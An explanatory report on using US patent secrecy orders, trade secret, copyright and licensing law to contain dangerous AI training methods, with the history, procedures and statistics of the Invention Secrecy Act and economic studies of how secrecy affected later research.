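# Patent secrecy orders and intellectual property control as tools against dangerous AI capabilities

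## What patents, trade secrets and secrecy orders control

Under intellectual property law, people can own inventions through patents, writings (including computer programs) through copyright, and, through trade secret law, valuable information that a business hides from its rivals. Governments can also use the patent system to keep inventions secret. In the United States, the patent office can issue a secrecy order, which keeps a patent application unpublished and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, points out that the country has no intellectual property statute written for AI. Courts and agencies therefore apply the general rules.

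Those rules might affect AI safety by controlling AI methods, meaning techniques for building, training or running an AI system. If a laboratory found a training method that gave models a dangerous capability, an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make weapons or break encryption, the laboratory or its government might be able to use intellectual property law to keep the method from spreading. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how to halt dangerous AI development, lists the Invention Secrecy Act, the statute behind secrecy orders, among the precedents to study for protecting "algorithmic secrets". *Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a forum post, explores a different plan, in which activists would patent useful AI techniques to slow their adoption. These patents would publish the techniques and forbid others to use them, whereas a secrecy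 order would keep them hidden.

### The patent bargain

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, which may be a product or a process. The state grants it in exchange for public disclosure. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the applicant must describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to replicate it. The invention must also be new, not obvious to such a person, and of a kind that the law allows to be patented. AI methods do not always meet this last condition. Once the patent is granted, its owner may stop others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date, after which anyone may use it.

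The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) stresses that a patent gives its owner only a right to exclude others. It does not give the owner a right to use the invention, because someone else may hold an earlier patent on part of it or another law may forbid its use. US law also does not require the owner to use the invention, so a laboratory could in principle patent a dangerous method, leave it unused and refuse everyone else permission to use it.

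A patent owner who refuses permission must still find infringers and sue them before a court can issue an injunction, an order to stop. Defendants commonly respond that the patent is invalid. The owner also cannot stop the US government, which may use any patented invention without permission as long as it pays compensation. This exception is a large gap in the owner's control over a method with military value.

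A patent also applies only in the country or region that granted it. A treaty lets an inventor start many national applications with a single filing, but each country or region decides for itself whether to grant a patent. In the US, the owner of a patented process can also block imports of products made with it, under the U.S. Code's *§ 154. Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*. That rule may not cover a model trained abroad with a patented method, since it is far from obvious that a file of numbers is a "product" in the statute's sense.

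The timing of patents also makes it harder to contain a method. The US office at first keeps an application confidential, but the statute, in the text given by FindLaw (2024), requires it to publish most applications promptly once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing date. From then until the office grants the patent, anyone can read how the method works and the applicant cannot stop them from using it. For that period, § 154 entitles the eventual owner only to a reasonable royalty from users who had actual notice of the published application, and only if the granted patent claims substantially the same invention. Congress extends a patent's term when the office takes more than three years from filing to grant it, which suggests that an 18-month wait between publication and grant is not unusual.

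A US applicant can keep an invention's description secret until the patent is granted, but only by giving up patents, and the power to forbid others from using the invention, in every country that publishes applications at 18 months. Under the rules in USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* (2022), the applicant can request nonpublication on the day of filing, but must certify that the invention has not been and will not be the subject of an application anywhere that requires publication at 18 months. An applicant who later decides to file abroad must withdraw the request first or notify the office within 45 days of filing there, or lose the US application. The only way to keep the description secret permanently is to withdraw the application before it is published, which means getting no patent. The exceptions to publication in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013) include applications that are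 no longer pending.

An invention can be patented only if it is new compared with the prior art, the existing knowledge an examiner checks it against. In many countries, prior art includes anything made available to the public anywhere in the world, in writing or in speech, before the filing date. An inventor's own conference talk counts, though some countries allow a grace period of 6 to 12 months. A laboratory that posts a paper about its method therefore has only that long to file in those countries, and in countries without a grace period it can no longer patent what the paper describes.

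### Trade secrets and copyright

Trade secret protection requires no application or examination. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§ 1839. Definitions* (2021), covers methods, techniques, processes and code, provided that the owner takes reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that it has economic value because others do not generally know it. Even information that an employee takes away in memory may qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*. The law forbids people to acquire a secret by theft, bribery, espionage or a breach of confidence, and to use or disclose it if they know or should know that it was obtained that way. The statute expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. A second laboratory that reaches the same training method through its own experiments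 may therefore use it, sell it or publish it, and publication would end the first laboratory's protection too. Trade secret law also lets the owner publish a dangerous method, because it protects the business's interest in secrecy and not the public's.

Copyright protects the way someone has expressed an idea, from the moment of writing and usually without registration. It does not protect the idea itself, so it does almost nothing to stop a method from spreading. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes the US statute, which excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Chambers accordingly places algorithms, training techniques and model architectures outside copyright, though copyright does cover the text of a paper or program that describes them. Anyone who understands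 a method can write new software that carries it out, a practice known as reimplementation. The Supreme Court has even allowed some copying for that purpose. In *Google v. Oracle*, it held that Google's reuse of the declaring code of the Java programming interface, the lines through which other programs call its functions, was fair use.

### Disclosure control and use control

A disclosure control is a rule that stops people from learning how to do something, while a use control stops them from doing it even if they already know how. While it holds, a disclosure control works on everyone who does not yet know the method, including people in countries whose courts would never enforce an American patent, but a single leak or independent discovery can undo it. A use control still applies after the method becomes public, but someone must detect each user and bring them to court.

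It is hard to detect when a company uses a patented training method. In *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who works on AI and holds a few software patents argues that a company could train with a patented technique without disclosing it, leaving the patent "essentially useless". The commenter adds that most techniques worth blocking for safety reasons are hard to identify in use. The remark is informal, but its reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because training happens inside the developer's own data centres and outsiders usually see only the finished model.

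A secrecy order controls disclosure. The U.S. Code's *§ 181. Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* directs the Commissioner of Patents to keep an invention secret when a defence agency concludes that publishing the application or granting the patent would harm national security. This power applies only to inventions in patent applications, so it does not reach a laboratory that never files. The commissioner also withholds the patent for as long as the order lasts. Without a patent the inventor cannot exclude others from using the invention, so American patent law cannot provide secrecy and exclusion at the same time.

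The table places these tools, and the others that later sections take up, by the kind of control that each provides.

| Tool | Disclosure control | Use control |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | Yes, by government order | No; the order holds back the patent |
| Secret patent (a patent or application that a state keeps classified) | Yes | Depends on the country's law |
| Born secret (the rule that certain nuclear information is classified from the moment it exists) | Yes, whoever produces the information | Not by itself |
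| Prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it takes place) | Yes | No |
| Trade secret | Yes, while the owner chooses secrecy | Only against people who obtained the secret wrongfully |
| Patent | No; it forces disclosure | Yes, for about 20 years in one country |
| Copyright | No | Over copying the code, not over using the method |
| Conditional licence (permission that excludes named uses) | No | Yes, against those who accept the terms |
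| Defensive patenting (acquiring patents to deter or answer lawsuits) | No | Available, but the owner does not mean to exercise it |
| Defensive publication (publishing an invention so that nobody can later patent it) | No; it discloses on purpose | No; it prevents anyone from gaining it |
| Buy and shelve (acquiring a technology or its owner to keep it out of use) | Yes, for know-how still unpublished | Yes, where the purchase includes patents |

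### Method, code and model weights

Someone who wants to contain a dangerous capability might try to control the method, the code that implements it, or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The law treats these three very differently.

The method is knowledge that can spread through a paper, a conversation or an employee who changes jobs. Patent applications describe the method, so patents and secrecy orders both target it. A recipient still needs data and computing power, sometimes a great deal of both, to turn the method into a model that has the capability.

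Code is the method written in a form that a machine can run. Copyright protects the code's text and trade secret law protects its confidentiality, but a capable team with a good description of the method can write its own version. Leaked or stolen code therefore mainly saves the recipient time.

Weights are the product of training. Wolters Kluwer's legal blog post *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a finished model as two files, a small program that defines the model's architecture and a much larger file of weights. The weights also run with a different program that has the same architecture, so copyright in the original program does little to stop someone who has the weights from using them.

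The large file of weights has surprisingly weak legal protection, given what it costs to produce. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably does not cover it, because an automated process, not a human author, sets the individual numbers, and because the numbers are functional. The counter-argument is that copying a program's machine code is infringement even though people cannot read that code either, and a person who takes weights copies them whole. As of mid-2026, Chambers reports, no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights, and bare numerical values do not fit any category of patentable invention. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that the EU's database right, which lasts 15 years and belongs only to makers based in the EU, might protect weights. But the EU's Court of Justice does not count money spent on creating a database's contents toward qualifying for the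 right, and training looks very much like creating them.

That leaves trade secret law and contracts. Developers often attach terms of use to their models that forbid harmful purposes, and these terms are effectively conditional licences. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would reliably enforce them without a copyright to support them, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. When they wrote in 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms, though some had suspended accounts.

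A secrecy order on a training method would not stop someone from stealing a model's weights, and a person who copies the weights has the capability without ever learning the method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and that a thief could strip out their safeguards, though it identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. People with ordinary access to a model can also train another one to imitate its answers without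 having the weights, a technique called distillation.

Guarding a model's weights does not stop a second laboratory from using the same method to train its own model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore treats the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate problems, and judges that protecting algorithmic secrets from theft is probably the more neglected of the two.

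## How a US invention secrecy order works

The US government can stop the publication of an algorithmic secret that reaches the patent office, using a power that dates from the First World War. A 1917 law allowed the Commissioner of Patents to keep an invention secret until the war ended if publishing it might help the enemy. In 1940 Congress dropped the requirement that the country be at war, and in 1942 it extended the power until the end of the Second World War. Peace treaties with Japan and Germany would have ended this temporary power, so Congress replaced it with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, now sections 181 to 188 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code.

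The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that Congress had never set out a rationale for secrecy in peacetime. Congress had instead tied the orders to an emergency. Under the act, an order in effect during a national emergency declared by the president lasts until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman declared one in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it formally lasted until September 1978. So for most of three decades, no agency had to justify keeping an old order in place. When the agencies reviewed their orders, they renewed 3,300 of them. In 1980 the patent office was still holding four secret applications that inventors had filed between 1933 and 1940.

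### Filing and screening

Every patent application goes through a security screening once it is filed (Locke 2019, *The Invention Secrecy Act*). This includes provisional applications, which are preliminary filings that secure an early filing date. Who does the screening depends on who owns the invention.

If the government has a property interest in an invention, for example because a government laboratory made it, the agency concerned reviews its own application. If the agency concludes that disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. Private applications go through two stages under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The patent office first shows the defence agencies any application whose disclosure might be detrimental. An agency must then conclude that disclosure "would be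 detrimental to the national security". The distinction between government and private inventions is less clear for federally funded research, which often gives the government a non-exclusive licence to the resulting invention. In 1980 the House committee found that nobody had settled whether such a licence counts as a property interest.

The defence agencies include the Defense Department and the Energy Department, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's patent role. Congress or the president has added others, such as NASA and the Department of Homeland Security. Within the Defense Department, the Defense Technology Security Administration now sends referred applications to the armed services through an electronic case system, according to its *Patent Security Reviews*.

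In fiscal 1979, the patent office received 107,409 applications, made 4,829 of them available to the defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those 243 applications, 200 already carried security classification markings when they arrived, mostly because government agencies or their contractors had filed them. The other 43 orders amount to about one for every 2,500 applications received.

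Once an agency asks for an order, the commissioner has no discretion to refuse. The House committee wrote that the patent office could do little more than try to talk an agency out of a request by pointing out that someone had already published the invention. A patent office official told Inventors Digest that they knew of no case in which the office had rejected an agency's recommendation. The committee also called the legal standard "subjective and absolute" because it depends on an agency head's opinion, and found that the Defense Department had delegated that judgment to officials far down its ranks.

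The government screens patent applications for secrecy because they explain inventions in detail. In 1950 the Navy's patent counsel told Congress that he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's new anti-fouling paint and defy them to analyse and copy it within a reasonable time. A patent application for the same paint would deserve a secrecy order, he said, because it "tells the complete story". Similarly, outsiders may struggle to work out an AI training method from the finished model but could read it in the patent application. Judgements about what needs secrecy can change. The Navy later patented another family of anti-fouling paints without a secrecy order and licensed it to 24 companies and other users.

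### The category list

Patent office examiners use a classified document, the Patent Security Category Review List, to help choose which private applications to refer. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, which handled patent secrecy for the military, compiled the list. According to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991), the edition then in use dated from January 1971. It had 24 pages, covered 21 groups of technology and had received only five pages of revisions since. Examiners also consulted the Militarily Critical Technologies List, a secret document of about 500 pages.

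The 1971 list is public because a researcher, Michael Ravnitzky, obtained it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), a policy research group that has long studied government secrecy. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) gives examples of its entries. They include obvious candidates for secrecy, such as chemical warfare agents and noise devices for psychological warfare, but also ordinary civilian goods, such as solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. One entry covers weapons systems with any component that would produce a "unique result", a description that fits almost any new weapon.

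Much less is known about later lists. In 2010 the government refused a Freedom of Information Act request for the current one. It has since released the May 2009 edition with almost everything blacked out, and Nestor found that copy unusable. The Federation of American Scientists has pointed out that the public does not know the actual scope of invention secrecy because the current criteria have not been released.

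No public evidence shows whether AI is on the current list, and the 1971 edition is too old to help. Nestor notes that the government's published examples of national security threats now include AI, so examiners plausibly refer some AI applications, but this does not establish that they do. Even a complete list would not settle the question, because the list only guides the examiners. The statute lets the commissioner refer any application whose disclosure might, in the commissioner's opinion, be detrimental to national security. In April 2012 the patent office asked for comments on whether to withhold economically significant patents as well, but Congress has not added economic security to the statute.

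Inventors get little warning of a secrecy order. The patent office's standard application form has a box to tick for applications connected with an existing secrecy order, but Nestor points out that neither the form nor the regulation it cites explains what might count as a threat.

### What each type of order allows

The commissioner can issue three types of secrecy order, which differ in how tightly they restrict the applicant. The descriptions below draw on USPTO's *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025) and the 1991 account of the procedure, and the figures come from the official statistics in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

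| Type of order | When the government uses it | What the applicant may do | New orders, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with a permit for foreign filing in certain countries | The technology is unclassified, but export controls apply to it | Use and disclose the invention for legitimate business within the export rules, and seek patents in the countries that the order names | 145 |
| Type 2, with a permit for disclosing classified information | The technology is classified, and the applicant has a security agreement with the Defense Department | Share it with cleared people, under the rules for other classified material | 103, including 9 for foreign applicants or governments |
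| Type 3, the general order | Neither of the others fits, for example because an independent inventor has no security agreement or a civilian agency asked for the order | Disclose it only with specific permission | 102, plus 6 from agencies outside the Defense Department |

Type 1 orders are the most common and the mildest. A company with a Type 1 order on a training method could keep using the method and share it with American business partners. A Type 3 order is much harder on an inventor who works alone or in an open laboratory, because every new colleague, investor or customer needs government permission to learn about the invention.

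Examiners continue to assess the application while the order is in force. If they find the invention patentable, they withhold the patent and send the inventor a notice that it would issue but for the order. In September 1979, 2,604 such notices were outstanding, so a large share of the secret applications described patentable inventions. But an invention does not have to be patentable to receive an order. The commissioner told the House committee that an agency's request depends only on whether disclosure would harm national security.

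A secrecy order covers the subject matter of the application and continues until the government rescinds it or lets it lapse, even if the applicant abandons the application. A laboratory that files therefore risks an order that it cannot end by withdrawing.

### Renewal, petitions and appeal

An order lasts for one year. The commissioner renews it for another year whenever the requesting agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. The statute still contains a clause on national emergencies and one that keeps orders in force throughout a war and for a year afterwards, but the patent office describes one-year terms as current practice.

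A secrecy order can stay in force after the technology it covers has been declassified. In November 1963 Conductron, a Michigan company, received an order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles that it made for the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced and partly because destroying the classified scrap was expensive, but the order remained in force until February 1975.

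An applicant can petition the patent office to rescind or modify the order, or to allow disclosure to particular people. The office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides. In its 2025 notice, the office estimated that it would receive 5 petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to disclose an invention or modify an order, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. According to USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), applicants cannot submit these petitions electronically, and the office keeps the secrecy files in a locked vault.

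After a refusal, the applicant may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the patent office. Between 1958 and 1980 three appeals reached the secretary's department, and in each case the government rescinded the order before the secretary decided. These cases suggest that an agency may prefer to give up an order rather than defend it, though three are too few to show that appeals succeed. Publicity has had a similar effect. In 1978 the National Security Agency dropped two orders on cryptographic inventions within months, after the inventors protested in public. As of 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or tested the act against the constitutional right to free speech.

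### Filing abroad and the penalties

Section 184 is meant to keep inventors from avoiding the American screening by applying for a patent in another country. Anyone who wants to file abroad needs a licence from the commissioner unless they filed in the United States more than six months earlier. The requirement applies to every invention made in the United States, whatever its subject or the inventor's citizenship.

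Most applicants hardly notice the licence requirement, because the patent office treats each US application as a request for a licence to file abroad and states on the filing receipt whether it has granted one. If the office takes no action within six months, the applicant may file abroad without a licence. Locke notes that this timing fits the international system, which gives an inventor twelve months from the first filing to apply in other countries and keep the original date. The six-month limit also puts the screeners under pressure. In January 1980, a new processing step had left about 27,000 applications waiting for security screening. This backlog of roughly 64 working days used up nearly half of the six months before a defence agency had seen any of the applications.

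Someone who files abroad without the required licence loses the right to a US patent, and any US patent already granted is invalid. The patent office can grant a retroactive licence, but only if the applicant filed abroad in error and the application contains nothing that would warrant a secrecy order. The office expects about 144 requests for retroactive licences a year.

If someone breaks a secrecy order, the commissioner may treat the invention as abandoned from the moment of the violation. The applicant then loses the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention. A wilful violation is also a crime under 35 U.S.C. § 186, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Wilfully filing abroad without a licence carries the same maximum penalty.

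The criminal penalty applies to anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention, including the inventor's colleagues and lawyers. It does not apply to a researcher who makes the same discovery independently and has never heard of the order. As of 1980, the Justice Department had not prosecuted anyone under this section. The threat of losing the patent may deter a company more than the fine, which Congress has not adjusted for inflation, but it does not deter someone who no longer wants a patent.

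### Compensation

Section 183 gives inventors a right to compensation for the damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention. An inventor can apply to the agency behind the order once the patent office gives notice that it would otherwise allow the patent. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may award up to 75 per cent of what it considers just compensation, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Alternatively, the inventor can wait until the government lifts the order and grants the patent, and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Full-time government employees cannot sue under the section over inventions they made in the government's service.

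Both routes to compensation require a patentable invention. The government could therefore impose secrecy on a method that patent law does not protect, such as an abstract algorithm, and owe the inventor nothing under section 183.

The House committee judged the right to compensation "more illusory than real". It learned that inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, while the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board and its predecessor had requested more than 41,000 orders over roughly the same period. The department had denied 10 of the claims, settled three before litigation and settled five during it. Congress had dealt with one through a private bill, and the other 10 were pending, five of them in court.

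Several features of the system explain this record. The agency that must pay also decides what the claim is worth, and it has little reason to hurry. It may also try to demand nearly as much evidence from the inventor as it could get through discovery in a lawsuit. Defence agencies also argued that an order does no damage if the government was the only possible buyer and chose not to buy. An inventor with a commercial market in mind has trouble proving the invention's value, because that usually means showing it to customers, which the order forbids.

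David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, had devised an explosive with a rubber binder and in 1955 was negotiating with the United Mine Workers, a trade union, to finance its production. He filed a patent application that July. In March 1956 a secrecy order prohibited him from describing the invention to anyone who did not already know of it, and the deal collapsed. The government lifted the order after about a year and never told him which agency had requested it. Any loss he suffered is difficult to price because it came from a contract he never signed.

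Large companies that were patient obtained larger settlements. International Telephone and Telegraph settled a claim over a radar invention in 1961 for $1 million plus yearly licence payments, and General Electric settled another in 1977 for $400,000, with a further $875,000 for future use. But both applications had come out of secrecy in 1945, and the settlements also covered the government's infringement of the patents that followed, so they are weak evidence of what secrecy alone is worth. More recently, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in 2014 over an order on their invention and settled in December 2015 for $63,000, according to documents collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

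Inventors who go to court may also face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence when its release would endanger national security. An inventor seeking payment for the government's use of an invention has to prove that use, and the proof may be classified. If the court upholds the privilege, it excludes that evidence and may have to dismiss a claim that the inventor cannot prove without it. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), however, a federal appeals court allowed an inventor whose application was still secret to seek compensation in a closed trial, provided that the trial court could hold one without endangering the secret. The judges reasoned that Congress could hardly have meant to grant a right to compensation that secrecy would cancel.

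### How many orders there are

The patent office reports its figures by fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. A John Doe order is a secrecy order on a private invention in which the government has no property interest. The 2017 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists (2017), and the later ones come from the same group's publications.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
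|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The number of secrecy orders in effect is high by historical standards. It stood at 6,149 at the end of 1958, moved between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next twenty years, and fell to about 3,500 by 1980. It has climbed recently because the government rarely rescinds an order. From 2020 to 2024, it imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81.

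New orders nearly tripled in 2024, to 356. The Navy requested 168 of them and the Air Force 113, and none was imposed on a private inventor. The table doesn't explain the increase or list the technologies involved, so it is unclear from these figures whether AI played any part. Some common estimates now look dated. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number at about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications, which was roughly right in 2020 but is only a seventh of the 2024 figure. With that many applications, 356 orders is still only about one for every 1,700.

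Nestor calculates that between 2020 and 2024, on average, 6,115 orders were in effect and the government imposed 15 new John Doe orders a year. The yearly number of new John Doe orders ranged from 0 to 29. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), by a patent attorney, gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 John Doe orders for fiscal 2025. Those numbers fit the trend, but Hansen cites no source, and the official statistics that the Federation of American Scientists has posted end with 2024.

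John Doe orders, which are imposed on private inventors, made up about 11 per cent of new secrecy orders from 2020 to 2024. Most of the rest covered work in which the government already had a stake, and which its agencies and contractors often had to keep secret anyway. The relevant precedent for an AI company working without government money is therefore the John Doe orders, which go to a few dozen inventors at most in a typical year.

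## What secrecy orders did to later research

A secret patent application leaves no public record, so economists can study the effects of a secrecy order only after the government lifts it. The largest release came at the end of the Second World War. From July 1940 the US patent office put about 11,200 applications under secrecy, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, and on 30 November 1945 it rescinded most of the orders still in force. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this episode to test whether secrecy kept the inventions hidden and to estimate what harm it did. An earlier version circulated as *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019).

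Gross traced 8,475 of the secret applications through the archives of three wartime agencies. By 1979, 6,353 of them had become patents. The study leaves out the Manhattan Project's nuclear patents, most of which stayed secret long after the war.

Officials picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations (references in later patents to earlier, related ones) as typical patents of the same class and year. Gross therefore compared them with 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy and left open. Gross also compared secret patents with one another, since an application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. On average, an order delayed the grant of a 1940 application by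 about two and a half years and had no measurable effect on the timing of a 1945 one.

### Whether the inventions stayed hidden

To test whether the orders kept inventions secret, Gross collected 1,143 word stems that first appeared in a patent title during the war. Nearly 100 of them, including "radar" and "penicillin", came from secret patents. Gross then counted how often each stem appeared in the text of open patents and in Google's collection of scanned books from 1935 to 1955.

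Before 1945, terms from secret patents spread no faster than other new terms. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed high for at least ten years. In the books, they gained about 0.4 uses per million words more than the other new terms did, which is large compared with the average of about 0.2 for all the terms. Terms from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump in the books.

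Successful secrecy would produce this pattern, but secrecy orders may not be the only cause. The government also classified its own military projects during the war, and much of that work became public at about the same time as the patents. Words are also a rough proxy for techniques, since a book can mention radar without explaining how to build one. The test compares one group of words with another, so it can't rule out leaks that left little trace in print.

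### Lost research and lost sales

Secrecy also seems to have held back later inventors, though only in Gross's subsample of patents whose owners had no contract with the government's wartime research office. In that group, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited later than patents that were reviewed but left open. For patents filed in 1945, the gap had reversed. The total swing of about 13 points made a secret patent filed in 1945 nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive at least one citation than one filed in 1940. Gross found an effect on a patent's first one or two citations but could not detect one on further citations, so secrecy may have mattered less for inventions that many people went on to use.

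Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original, when a 1940 invention was usually still secret but a 1945 invention was already public. The gap fades among later patents. Gross concludes that secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make inventors forget the subject permanently.

There was no detectable loss of later research when the secret patents came from government research contractors, possibly because contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. Contractors held 60 to 80 per cent of the secret patents, so the evidence of lost research comes from the minority held by others.

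Firms that received many orders tended to leave the field. The table covers owners that had patented in a field before 1940 and received at least one order in it. It compares owners whose wartime applications in the field were all made secret with owners for whom almost none were, and gives the drop in the probability of patenting there after the war.

| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
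|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 points | 30 points | 25 points |
| Without a wartime research contract | 40 points | 38 points | 26 points |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | 67 points | 65 points | 40 points |
| With a wartime research contract | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped filing. Gross leans towards the view that they stopped inventing, because small firms reacted most, while earlier research suggests that large firms are more willing to replace patents with trade secrets. At a meeting in August 1945, however, representatives of several agencies feared that a peacetime programme would lead inventors to hide their work instead of patenting it. That would make a dangerous method harder to contain, since a firm that stops filing also puts its work beyond the reach of secrecy orders.

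The evidence on sales comes from the product catalogues of one chemical manufacturer, Du Pont. Gross searched them for 572 new chemical terms, 45 of which came from secret patents. None of the 45 appeared in the 1944 catalogue, compared with 50 of the other 527. One appeared in 1946, compared with 59 of the others. By 1949 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Secrecy apparently kept some products off the market for a few years, although other firms may have sold substitutes.

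No one knows whether the programme reduced invention in the country as a whole. The fields with the most orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, and Gross had no clean control group to compare them with.

### Orders under the 1951 act

US patents did not list citations until February 1947, so Gross's citation data exclude every patent granted while the wartime orders were in force. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) addresses this gap with peacetime orders. It identifies 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that the government kept secret under the Invention Secrecy Act and later released.

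Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so the researchers studied the older public patents on which each secret invention had built. Suppose two older patents in the same field have received the same number of citations, and a different new invention then builds on each. One new invention is put under a secrecy order and the other becomes an ordinary patent. If publication helps other inventors, the older patent behind the published invention should later receive more citations than the other older patent.

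To make this comparison, the researchers first paired each secret patent with open patents of the same technology class and filing year, all handled by examiners who had worked on at least one secret application. They then matched the older patents behind the two groups on class, filing year, US or foreign ownership, and the number of citations received by the time of the order. In those years the patent office published nothing before grant, which typically took about two years, so a short order changed little. The main estimate therefore uses only orders that lasted more than three years. That left 505 older patents behind secret inventions and 1,244 behind open ones.

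While the orders lasted, the older patents that secret inventions built on received 1.35 fewer citations on average than those behind open inventions. The study reports this as a 41 per cent reduction, using the average for both groups together as the base. Against the open group alone, the reduction is about 36 per cent. The study's figure rose to 45 per cent when the researchers extended the count to five years after the secret patents came out, so the lost work did not return once secrecy ended. A statistical model better suited to counts gives smaller reductions, of 29 and 33 per cent. Together, these estimates suggest a loss of about a third.

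The researchers tested other explanations for the result. Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, as one would expect if secrecy was the cause. Later patents with similar text also became scarcer, so the finding does not depend on citations. Citations also fell among companies without Defense Department research contracts and in technology classes that had received no orders, which makes it less likely that the decline came from inventors in sensitive fields avoiding the patent office.

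The researchers also found a clear loss of citations from inventors more than 500 kilometres from the older patent's owner, but no significant loss from those closer. They suggest that people who work near each other learn through other channels and depend less on patent documents. The study measured distance from the older patent's owner, who may live far from the secret inventor, so this is only loose evidence about how secret inventions leak.

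Research on the opposite policy supports the same conclusion. Patenting and research spending rose after the patent office began publishing most applications at 18 months, according to an analysis published by CEPR, a network of economists. Secrecy orders themselves are still relatively underexplored, according to Vernhes's *Patent Secrecy and Defense Innovation*, a later paper that uses declassified patents from several countries.

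### What patent records miss

A citation shows that a later invention resembles an earlier one, but not that the later inventor learned anything from the earlier patent. In the 1940s patent examiners added most citations themselves after searching for related work, so a later patent could cite a secret invention even if the later inventor had never heard of it. Citations therefore measure how much patented work followed in the same area. They exclude work that a company kept as a trade secret, published only as a paper or built without seeking a patent.

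Neither study shows what foreign governments learned. De Rassenfosse and colleagues left foreign citations out of their count, but including them would have helped little. A military laboratory that obtained a radar design from a spy would have no reason to mention it in an American patent application or a published book. A historian would need the laboratory's own records to find out. Gross's finding that secrecy worked therefore covers only open publications, and doesn't show whether the orders stopped adversaries with intelligence services, who were their intended targets.

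The peacetime study also covers only orders the government had already lifted. Orders in its sample lasted about four years on average. It therefore leaves out inventions that are still secret after decades, which could well be the ones officials considered most dangerous.

Economists count lost follow-on research as a harm of secrecy, but preventing that research would be much of the purpose of restricting a dangerous AI method. A reduction of a third is still far from containment. In the peacetime study, the older patents behind secret inventions still received an average of 2.33 citations each while the orders were in force, against 3.72 for the open group. Such a reduction might usefully slow a whole field, but it would offer little protection if a single successful imitator could do severe harm.

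### Applying the results to AI

Neither study examines software separately. Only 18 of the 725 secret patents that de Rassenfosse and colleagues matched were in the class for computers and data processing, while radar, explosives and materials were much more common. Cryptography is the wartime field most similar to AI methods. Officials ordered secrecy for about 45 per cent of the cryptographic applications in Gross's data, and two stayed secret until 2000. But Gross's estimates don't separate cryptography from other fields, and many cipher inventions of the period were machines.

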